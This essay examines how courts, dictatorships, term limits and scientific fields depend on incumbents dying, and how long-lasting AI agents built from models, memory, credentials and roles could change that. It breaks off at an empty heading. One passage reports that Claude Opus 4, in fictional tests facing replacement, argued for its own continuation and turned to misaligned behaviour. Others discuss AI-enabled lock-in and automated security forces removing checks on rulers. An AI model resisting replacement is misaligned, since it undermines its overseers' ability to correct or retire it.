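# Institutions that depend on people dying, and what long-lasting AI agents would change

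## How institutions depend on death, and in what sense an AI agent lasts

A federal judge in the United States holds office for life. When the judge dies or steps down, the president and Senate then in office choose a successor. Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software, held the same seat. A life term would then set no limit, and the seat would become vacant only when somebody decided to remove the agent.

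Many institutions depend on people dying, as life appointments do, though usually nobody has stated this. Fortunes are divided among heirs. Leading scientists die and newcomers enter their fields. Older workers free jobs for younger ones, organisations lose what their veterans knew, and public opinion shifts as one generation of voters succeeds another. Endowments and companies are a useful comparison because they hold property and have no natural lifespan, so their history shows how owners behave when death does not force them to give it up.

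### Four ways of depending on death

Death does different work in different institutions, and it helps to keep four kinds of dependence apart.

| How the institution depends on death | Example |
|---|---|
| A legal rule takes effect at death, or counts from it | Wills, estate tax, life tenure, copyright that runs for 70 years after the author dies |
| Death opens a vacancy | A professor dies and the university hires a younger one |
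| Death replaces one generation's views with another's | Voters born in the 1930s die while voters born in the 2000s join the rolls |
| Death destroys what only one person knew | An engineer dies without having written down how the old plant works |

Each kind breaks in a different way when the holder does not die. A legal rule that waits for a death never takes effect. Legislators have already had to deal with this in copyright, because a company has no death to count from. In the United States, copyright in a work that an employee makes for a company lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. Vacancies don't require a death, since they also open when someone resigns or leaves for any other reason. The succession of generations requires more than leaving a job, because pensioners go on voting and arguing. Social scientists use the term cohort replacement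 for change in a population's average views that happens because older people die and younger people arrive, without anyone changing their mind. For knowledge, by contrast, death is plainly a loss, and a more complete one than retirement, because a retired engineer will usually still answer questions.

One death can have several of these effects at once. When a professor with a life appointment dies, the contract ends, a post opens, the department loses a supporter of the old way of doing things, and some unpublished know-how disappears.

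### Death and other turnover

Turnover is the replacement of the people or agents who hold positions, and death causes only part of it. American presidents leave after at most two elected terms, mostly in good health, and many countries retire their judges at a fixed age. Saying that an institution "depends on death" therefore requires specifying how much of its turnover death causes and how far the other exits would make up for it if death stopped.

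Still, an incumbent (whoever now holds a post, a fortune or a leading place in a field) can campaign to repeal a term limit, or install a friend and come back later, but cannot avoid death in either way. Ageing also leads to many voluntary retirements, because people give up posts when they tire, fall ill or want to spend their remaining years on something else. Without ageing, some of those retirements would not happen, though it is hard to say how many. These effects do not make death a good policy, because it comes at random times and removes able incumbents as readily as obstructive ones.

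The worry about what would happen if incumbents stopped dying is older than AI agents. In *Institutional Longevity* (2009), the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross asked what institutions people would need if medicine learned to control ageing. Accidents, violence and suicide would still kill people, and he put the resulting median life expectancy at around 600 years. He argued that democracies are tolerable because the old guard eventually goes, even without term limits, and that the same holds for judges, tenured professors and public intellectuals. He invited readers to imagine a popular cultural activity they dislike lasting for centuries because its supporters do. Stross called ageing "a ghastly illness", but he thought existing political and social structures do not suit longer lives. The essay is short and offers no data, so it is most useful as a statement of the mechanism.

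Stross's 600-year-olds would at least be recognisable individuals, since a person's body, memory and legal identity end together. An AI agent consists of parts that last for very different lengths of time.

### The layers of an AI agent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, treats an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, a trained system stored as a file of numbers called weights. H is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, credentials and instructions. E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Much of what an agent does depends on the harness. As evidence, the review cites SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers showed that the commands and feedback available to a model affect its results even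 when the model stays the same.

Zhu and Cai then argue that persistence "is not one capability", and they split it into six:

- A conversation can carry over from one turn to the next.
- A task can pause and resume.
- An agent can store observations from past encounters.
- It can keep procedures that it has learned, as Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, did by saving working code in a library.
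- The surroundings can stay changed after the agent has turned to something else.
- Authority can persist, when credentials or permission to act outlive the interaction for which somebody granted them.

An agent may have any of these without the others. The review treats lasting authority as a different risk from lasting memory, because an agent that repeatedly modifies live systems may keep doing so after policies change or after its actions begin to affect new people. It also found much stronger public evidence that agents can finish bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. This limits what can be said today about software holding a post for decades, although the review covers literature only up to August 2026 and the field moves quickly.

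Six layers of an AI agent matter for posts, property and influence: the running instance, the weights, the memory, the credentials, the role, and the company behind them. An AI agent is persistent if its memory, authority or role continues indefinitely unless someone ends it. This definition leaves out the instance and the weights because an agent can persist while both change.

The instance, one running copy of a model, is the shortest-lived layer. Many instances of a model can run at once, and a company can stop one and start another at any moment. Software increasingly hides these interruptions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a test version of a service in *Laidiena piezīmes*, the Latvian edition of its release notes. Developers' agents work in "durable sessions" that continue across turns, and OpenAI handles recovery after a failure. The customer deals with the session, which can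 outlast any process serving it.

### How long models stay in service

A model's weights can last as long as someone stores the file, but companies keep models in service for a much shorter time. The table gives the time from the date in a model's name (for Google, the listed release date) to the date the company withdraws that version from developers. It draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent schedules from OpenAI and Google.

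| Model | Withdrawal date | Months in service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2026 | 16 |

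Most of the recent entries fall between one and two years. Customers get short notice by the standards of human employment at this level: at least 60 days from Anthropic, and at least six months from OpenAI for its generally available models. Models are withdrawn mainly because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public, not because they wear out. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), that cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models, so old ones make way for new ones.

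Retirement here means the company stops answering requests to the model. In the same document, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and archives the transcript. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything at other AI labs.

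OpenAI has said something similar about one model, though its statement falls well short of a policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in May 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. In July 2026 a coalition of GPT-4o's admirers asked OpenAI at least to promise not to delete that model, and by October the company had not replied, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Google describes its retired versions as "permanently deactivated", which rules out access but leaves open whether the files are kept.

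A model's retirement differs most from a human death in that it can be reversed. As long as the model's file is kept, the model can return to work whenever somebody pays for the computers to run it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model and that researchers and developers can request access. The company also set up a newsletter for essays that the model generates. It has not committed to doing the same for other models.

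### Memory, credentials and the role

Memory is stored outside the weights, in files and databases, and companies have been extending it quickly. OpenAI launched the first version for ChatGPT in April 2024 to store things that users asked it to remember. A newer system, Dreaming, draws conclusions from a user's past conversations without being asked and revises them as the user's life changes, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Depending on the plan and the country, it can use past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. *Memory in ChatGPT* also states that the system does not keep every detail and that users can review and remove what it has kept.

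Personal agents combine this kind of memory with the ability to act. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. It can act on details that a person mentioned only once. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) gives the example of recalling friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Muse can pay with one-time card numbers, and Meta has announced support for a password manager so that it can use the person's existing logins. Each Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, which also stores the user's data and credentials (Meta, 2026).

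Credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that let an agent act on somebody's behalf. By default, many of them work until someone revokes them. They can instead have an expiry date, after which the agent's authority lapses unless someone renews it. OpenAI announced expiry dates for the keys that developers' software uses in the same release notes as durable sessions. Administrators can also set a maximum lifetime for new keys, but this limit applies only if an organisation turns it on.

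The role is the agent's assignment, such as keeping a firm's accounts or managing a family's investments. It can pass from one model to the next with little disruption. When OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT in February 2026, it automatically moved the conversations and projects that relied on them to GPT-5.2, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Cleans Up ChatGPT Lineup, Drops GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models*. Google offers developers aliases, which are fixed names that always point to the newest stable version of a model, so a business's software can keep using the same name while the model behind it changes. This is a small part of the legal problem of telling which agent is which.

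All of this depends on the company that trains the models, stores the memory and chooses the replacement. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is guaranteed for as long as the company exists, and companies have no natural lifespan.

### If the holder never leaves

Companies replace models far more often than people die or retire, yet the agent holding a post may never change. If one agent held a seat for 25 years and received a new model every 16 months, it would use about nineteen models. In Zhu and Cai's notation, each upgrade changes M to M′ and leaves H, E and U the same, so the new model starts with the previous model's memory, credentials and instructions.

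Whether that counts as turnover depends on how much a successor model differs from the model it replaces. The two are often trained by the same company on similar data, but they can differ enough for people to mind. 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep GPT-4o, which suggests that many users did not regard its replacements as the same thing. Human succession also changes more than manner or ability. A new judge has a different career and different obligations, and is chosen by different people, whereas a model's maker releases its successor without anyone considering rivals for the role.

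An agent can stay in place without any wish to survive, if its contract renews automatically and nobody reviews it. There is also some evidence of active resistance. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and when the scenario left no other option, it went on to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". These tests show what a model can do under pressure more than what deployed agents usually do.

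The same question applies to a court, a fortune, a scientific field or an electorate: what would happen if the holder never left and the institution's other rules stayed the same? The answer depends partly on how much death contributes now, since an institution that gets nearly all its turnover from fixed terms would hardly change. It also depends on which layer of the agent does the holding. For a bank account, it is the credentials. For opinions, it is largely the weights, because they contain the model's leanings, and a successor trained on similar data may repeat them. For a judge's seat, it is the role, so nineteen successive models could serve without creating a vacancy for a president or a Senate to fill. At the extreme, the bad outcome is lock-in, a state in which some feature of society has become very unlikely ever to change. Some effects will be welcome, though, since an engineer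 who never leaves never takes away the knowledge of the old plant.

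## Rulers, judges and term limits

Economists study rulers who die in office because the timing of their deaths is close to random. Most changes of leader have causes that also affect what comes next. Voters throw out governments in recessions, for instance, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast. A heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so if growth shifts afterwards, the change of leader is probably the reason.

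### What changes when a ruler dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassination may itself be a response to conditions in the country. The other 77 died naturally or in accidents, and growth data were usable for 57 of them. For each of the 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death so that disruption from the handover would not affect the comparison.

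Growth jumps about anyway, so some change between the two periods is to be expected. Jones and Olken estimated how large the changes would be if leaders made no difference, using the normal variability of growth in each country, and compared this with the changes that they observed. The ratio of the two variances, J, should be about 1 if leaders do not matter. It came out at 1.31. The size of a leader's effect then follows from

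θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / (T × (1 − ρ))

Here θ is the effect on yearly growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average, σ is the normal variation in growth (about 6 percentage points), T is the five-year window, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If ρ is zero, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grows that much faster is about a third larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

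The deaths changed growth, but the mean change was almost exactly zero because some countries did much better after a leader died and others did worse. China's economy grew 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land and faced a guerrilla war, and grew 2.4% a year after his death.

Nearly all of this effect comes from autocracies. The estimated effect rises to 2.1 percentage points for autocrats and is strongest in countries without political parties. Jones and Olken found no effect on growth for democratic leaders, but their sample included only 22 of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits the general picture that a ruler's death matters most where nothing else constrains the ruler.

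### Regimes usually outlive their rulers

Policies can change a great deal while the same group stays in power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, asked how often a dictator's death brings down the regime, meaning the group that rules and the rules by which it does so. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The figures below come from their own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

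| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Uzbekistan is typical of what happens when a dictator dies of natural causes. When Islam Karimov died in 2016 after 25 years in power, the constitution required the chairman of the Senate to take over. The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead, and hardly anyone in the elite objected. The people around such a dictator chose to support him until his death and have a lot to lose from a fight, so they tend to settle on a successor quickly.

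The gap between the two columns partly reflects which regimes were strong to begin with. A coup or a revolt is a sign that a regime was already in trouble, whereas rulers who died in office had mostly secured their position, with an average of 16 years in power against seven for the rest. Even so, the left-hand column alone gives little hope to people waiting for a dictator to die. When a death did bring the regime down, a new autocracy followed in 70% of cases. Regimes built around one person, without a strong party or army behind them, were more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed on the leader's death.

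These findings are compatible with those on growth, because a ruler's death in office quite often changes policy but seldom replaces the political system. The Chinese Communist Party survived Mao's death, but economic policy changed completely within a few years. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022), a later study of rulers who had lasted at least twenty years, also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after such a ruler leaves power, though democracy follows in only about a quarter of cases.

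### Would dictators who did not age rule much longer?

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the worst regimes of the twentieth century changed mainly because their leaders died. In his summary for Econlib (2005) of a chapter on totalitarianism, he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. He argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. That is hard while freer countries exist, because future leaders have to learn from those countries to avoid falling behind, and they find what they see there demoralising. He concluded that the technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

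Stalin reportedly had a programme to make himself immortal. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report that Caplan saw an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if it had worked. Their guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He had fitted a Cox model, which estimates how factors such as age change the chance of an event over time, to a database of political leaders. When he removed the effect of age, the model estimated that the average authoritarian ruler, who lasts about 12 years, would last about four years longer.

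Sandberg explains that most dictators lose power to the people around them. The risk of being overthrown is high at first, when a new ruler has many enemies, and drops as he gets rid of them. It then slowly rises again, and ageing explains only part of that rise. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long study of how advanced AI could stabilise institutions, contrasted Sandberg's analysis, then unpublished, with Caplan's claim and left the question open.

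Sandberg and Caplan disagree partly about which rulers to count. Sandberg's average includes the many who lose power within a few years, for whom old age matters little. Caplan has Stalin and Mao in mind. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years and left office after the Cold War, death was the most common exit, at 31%. It accounted for 40% of exits among those with highly personal rule, and for half among those who were also at least 65. Coups removed only 10% of the long-serving leaders. Stalin and Brezhnev, the two longest-serving Soviet leaders, both died in office of natural causes.

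The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring because he cared less about the average dictator than about the few who might hold power for a very long time. He argued that if 2% of dictators could work out how to keep unbreakable control of a country for a thousand years, the existing data would probably not show it. Others replied that without ageing, the dictators' most capable opponents would also live on, and that these opponents are far more numerous and better at cooperating. That is true, but the secure dictators who concerned Cotton-Barratt can imprison or kill their opponents first.

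The average age of dictators has risen from 55 in 1950 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. He attributes the rise to better medicine and better strategies for staying in power, and puts less weight on dictators taking office later in life. He also links it to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. The link to growth is hard to reconcile with Jones and Olken's finding that neither a leader's age nor the length of his rule predicted how growth changed once he died.

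### Two risks of losing power

A simple calculation shows why Caplan and Sandberg could both be right. If a ruler can leave only through overthrow or death, and each has a fixed chance every year, the expected length of rule is roughly 1 divided by the sum of the two chances. With a 10% chance of overthrow and a 2% chance of death, that is 1/0.12, or about 8 years. Without death, it is 1/0.10, or 10 years.

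| Yearly chance of overthrow | Expected rule with a 2% chance of death | Expected rule without death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 33 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 48 years | 1,000 years |

The numbers are only illustrative, because real risks are not constant and the chance of death rises steeply with age. For the insecure ruler in the top row, death accounts for one exit in six, and abolishing it adds two years in office. For the fairly secure ruler in the middle row, it accounts for two exits in three, and abolishing it adds 67 years.

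The same arithmetic illustrates Cotton-Barratt's point. If 98 of 100 rulers belong in the top row and two in the bottom row, the average rule with death lasts about nine years, and the two secure rulers look like ordinary long-lived dictators. Without death, the average rises to about 30 years, and those two account for two-thirds of the hundred rulers' total years in power.

Much therefore depends on whether anything could lower the chance of overthrow. At present, even a feared ruler needs other people. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that when crowds fill the streets, the outcome usually depends on whether the security forces protect the leader or stand aside. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia reportedly dismissed a small number of National Guard members for refusing to deploy.

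*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have been more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed them for labour, taxes and military service. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. The paper's main comparison is with countries that live largely on oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, institutions everywhere could become less responsive to what people want, without anybody planning it.

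*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that a regime's own supporters join or do nothing to stop from rebellions that succeed even though those supporters stay loyal. Automated forces that reliably served the regime would rule out the first kind, which is one of the main ways rulers are overthrown. A large enough advantage in strength would rule out the second.

All of this assumes that the automated forces obey the ruler, but methods for making AI systems do what their owners want are still imperfect. The company that supplies the forces, or whoever controls their credentials, could also have the same opportunities to overthrow the ruler that a palace guard had. The chance of overthrow might therefore fall by less than in the example. A human dictator with a robot army would also still grow old and die. The right-hand column of the table would apply only if medicine stopped ageing or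 an AI agent held the office.

### Judges who serve for life

Some democracies deliberately put their judges in a similar position. Federal judges in the United States serve "during good Behaviour", and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. In more than two centuries it has removed eight, none of them from the Supreme Court. The rule is meant to keep judges independent, since a judge who is hard to remove has less reason to please anyone. As a result, nearly all turnover comes from judges dying or choosing to leave.

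Vacancies on the US Supreme Court mostly arise because justices decide to leave. Between 1955 and 2020, three justices died in office and 23 retired or resigned, though many of the retirements were consequences of old age. Hugo Black resigned in September 1971 and died eight days later. William Douglas left in 1975 after a severe stroke.

Justices also try to leave under a president who will appoint someone like them, and death limits how long they can wait. Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not step down while Barack Obama was president. She died in September 2020, and Donald Trump filled her seat with Amy Coney Barrett, a judge of very different views. A justice who never aged could wait out any number of unfriendly presidents and retire only under a friendly one, so the seat might change hands regularly without the court changing much.

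Longer lives have already lengthened tenures on the US Supreme Court. Justices who left before 1970 had served about 15 years on average, and those who left over the following 35 years had served about 26. Judicial independence evidently doesn't require life tenure, since most other countries set a retirement age or a fixed term for judges. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single 12-year term and must leave at 68 even if the term hasn't ended.

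Life tenure would not fully protect an AI judge's independence. The law could forbid anyone to remove the agent, but its supplier could still change how it decides cases by releasing a new model.

### How presidents get round term limits

Sandberg proposed term limits for incumbents who do not age. He suggested, half seriously, that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. Term limits have the advantage of taking effect on a known date, but incumbents can fight them.

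Research by Kristin McKie, cited by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, found that about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed. Leaders who succeed tend to stay in power for a long time. Of the thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, twelve stayed at least another decade, died in office, or both. The exception was Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, whom a revolt drove out seven years after his extension. Vladimir Putin reset his term count in 2020 and can now stay until 2036, when he will be 83.

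The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and her co-authors surveyed presidents in office since 2000 and found that about a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power, almost entirely by legal means. Most amended the constitution. Others adopted a new one and argued that earlier terms no longer counted, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the rule, delayed elections, or installed a successor they expected to control. Courts seldom stopped them. The attempts that failed did so mainly because of broad public resistance.

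Recent cases follow the same pattern. El Salvador's legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, abolished presidential term limits in July 2025. In Togo, a new constitution in 2024 moved executive power from the president to a "president of the council of ministers", a post with no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, who had been president since 2005, took the new post the following year and so kept executive power without breaking a term limit on the presidency.

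### AI systems in public office

A few governments have already given AI systems official positions, though with much less power than the titles suggest.

The best known is Diella, in Albania. Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state information agency built it as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government then gave it ministerial rank to fight corruption. A year after Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as a minister for public procurement, it had become entangled in a scandal over public tenders.

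Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment, arguing that the government had invented a ministry with no basis in law. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). But the judges held that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. They also found that the case did not concern a specific constitutional office-holder whose appointment they could review. On that reading, Diella's title has little legal force, because Diella is something the government uses and human officials keep the powers and the blame.

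The United Arab Emirates chose a more modest title for its "National Artificial Intelligence System": advisory member of the cabinet. In June 2025 its prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the system would take on this role from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Ministers still make the decisions. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025 when it announced an AI board member, SKAI, with a vote. That vote decides little unless the other directors are split, and the state, which owns the fund, still chooses the board's members.

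None of these systems could keep its position if the people who installed it wanted it removed. In the terms of the two-risk example, their chance of removal is high, so their inability to die hardly matters yet. But they may still gain influence less visibly, by accumulating knowledge. An adviser that attends and records every cabinet meeting for twenty years will know more about past decisions than any minister who has been there for two. Senior civil servants have long had this advantage over ministers, but retirement limits how long each of them can keep it.

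### What a term limit would apply to

If a country wanted to limit how long an AI agent could hold a post, its legislature would have to choose which of the agent's layers the limit applied to, since some layers can outlast others.

| The limit applies to | What has to end | How the same policy could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | One running copy | The supplier starts another copy |
| The model | One set of weights | A successor model takes over the memory and instructions |
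| The supplier | One company's models | A rival's model receives the same memory and instructions |
| The policy | The instructions and aims themselves | Officials adopt them again |

A term limit on AI instances would achieve nothing, and a four-year limit on models would rarely apply, because companies already replace both in less than four years. Under either rule, an office could change hands many times and still work the same way.

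In Jones and Olken's formula for rulers, the change that shows up when one leader replaces another depends on ρ, the similarity between them. As ρ approaches 1, the change disappears, however much influence each leader has. Jones and Olken warn that their tests would therefore miss the influence of leaders whose successors resembled them. An AI model and its successor from the same company are likely to have a high ρ, especially if the successor inherits the earlier model's memory and instructions. Requiring a different supplier should lower ρ, but how far is uncertain, because AI companies train on much of the same material and copy each other's methods.

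Putting the limit on the policy would be stricter than any term limit on human leaders. When a president's term ends, voters can elect someone who promises to continue the same policies, and they often do. The term limit only makes them choose again, without the incumbent as an option. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is for people other than the supplier to make a new appointment, with real alternatives to choose from. An automatic upgrade involves no such choice, and because it isn't visible, it is also unlikely to provoke the public resistance that has defeated many presidents.

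A ruler can stay in power after leaving office, as Putin did in Russia. The constitution barred him from a third consecutive term in 2008, so Dmitry Medvedev became president and Putin became prime minister until he returned to the presidency in 2012. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count those four years as part of Putin's rule because their data record who actually held power. Anyone enforcing a term limit on AI agents would have to make a similar judgment about a successor model by asking who chose it and whose instructions it follows.

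Human placeholders have ambitions of their own. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 to a successor he had chosen, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During the protests of January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post too and arrested his allies, and the elite quickly declared its loyalty to Tokayev. Fear of this keeps most autocrats from naming a successor. A successor model trained to continue the same policy carries less of that risk, but imperfect training may still lead it to depart from the policy in ways nobody intended.

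## Leading scientists and the entry of new ideas

Term limits can't remove much of a leading scientist's influence, because it comes from reputation, former students and co-authors rather than from an office. The physicist Max Planck, who began quantum theory, thought that only death reliably ended this influence, a view usually shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time." In his autobiography, published after his death in 1947, he wrote that a new scientific truth does not win by persuading its opponents, but "because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it.

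Planck's remark doesn't explain why the opponents matter so much. Older scientists may be unable to change their minds, so a field has to wait for a younger generation to replace them. Or they may keep newcomers out, in which case the field only needs them to leave, and retirement or a fixed term might work as well as death.

### How scientists received Darwin and moving continents

The episode that prompted Planck's remark fits it badly. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, but that work seems to have been generally accepted little more than ten years after his first failed attempts to draw attention to it. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to persuade other physicists, was fourteen years older.

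In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond checked Planck's remark against British scientists' reception of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Among the great majority who accepted evolution by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they accepted it. The few who still rejected it were on average almost ten years older than the rest. Planck was therefore right about the last holdouts, but most of the field accepted evolution while those holdouts were still alive.

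In geology, by contrast, senior scientists were at first more likely to accept a new idea. Peter Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s and early 1970s, when their field came to accept that continents move. Until 1963, the few who took up the idea were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who did not. The gap began to close only in 1966, as strong evidence from the sea floor came in, and then reversed. Messeri thinks senior scientists accepted the idea earlier because supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and they were better able to take that risk.

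Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, cites results like these along with the philosopher Brad Wray's conclusion that Planck's principle is a myth. Calling it a myth may go too far, because all these studies concern theories that were eventually accepted. If older scientists suppressed a good idea permanently, it would not appear in the data.

### What happened when 452 leading scientists died

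Scientific revolutions are rare, and once the evidence is in, ignoring one puts any scientist at a disadvantage. Established scientists may have more power over ordinary research, where no single result settles which approach is best. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They began with 12,935 elite researchers, about 5% of the profession, chosen by grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of the US national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their average age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

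To define the stars' fields without relying on who cited or worked with whom, Azoulay and his co-authors used an algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It matches papers by the words in their titles and abstracts and by keywords that professional indexers assign. They took every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was last author, the position that marks the head of the laboratory. Each of these papers and its matches formed one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had twelve such papers, and one of them, about how yeast forms spores, had 72 matches. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, and the median subfield contained 58 papers by the time the star died.

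For comparison, the economists looked for papers in the same journal and year by living stars of similar age, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They built 31,142 control subfields around these papers in the same way, and gave each one the date of death from the subfield it matched. They then estimated the number of papers y in a subfield in a given year as

E[y] = exp(β₀ + β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Died + subfield age + year + subfield)

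After is 1 in the years after the date of death and 0 before it, and Died is 1 only for subfields whose star actually died. β₂ is the effect of the death. The last three terms control for the life cycle of subfields, the general growth of science and permanent differences between subfields.

After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6% (β₂ = 0.082). Neither figure includes the star's own papers. The rise grew each year and after five years had fully offset the fall in co-authors' papers. It was concentrated among papers that later became influential.

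| Long-run citations, compared with all biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the people who entered the subfield were established scientists from other fields, not the new generation Planck expected. They worked on the subfield's central questions and brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited no work from within the subfield grew by about 14%, while the number that did cite such work did not grow. Few of the new papers overturned accepted views in the field.

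Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. It was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age, so deaths in old age may do much less for science than early ones. The newcomers wrote papers in the dead star's field that they would otherwise have written in other fields, so their total output did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science as a whole gained.

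### What had kept outsiders away

The stars turning down their rivals' grant applications and papers can't explain an effect of this size, because too few of them were in a position to do so. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in their last five years. Another three had edited journals.

Azoulay's team then compared how much the number of papers by outsiders increased in different kinds of subfields. The last four rows of the table cover only the subfields of the more highly cited stars.

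| Feature of the star or subfield | Increase where it is low | Increase where it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Similarity of the papers in the subfield | 22% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's co-authors | 16% | 9% |
| Co-authors on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

The first two rows suggest that the most eminent scientists deterred outsiders, who probably expected a challenge to fail and so stayed away without anyone having to stop them. The last three rows suggest that a star's circle can keep outsiders out of a field after the star dies, since fewer outsiders entered where former co-authors had more influence over funding and journals. This evidence is weaker because these are correlations, many of the differences are not statistically significant, and the −8% could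 easily be zero.

Even so, stubborn belief explains little here, because outsiders brought in new ideas as soon as the star died, without anyone having to change their mind first. The obstacle was more likely the reception they expected from the star and from the people who allocated grants and journal space. Control over hiring may also deter outsiders, but the study did not test this. If expected reception was the obstacle, a field needs its leading figures to have less control over it, and death is only one way for that to happen. Death may not even be enough if their allies still control the grants.

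### Older scientists and slower fields

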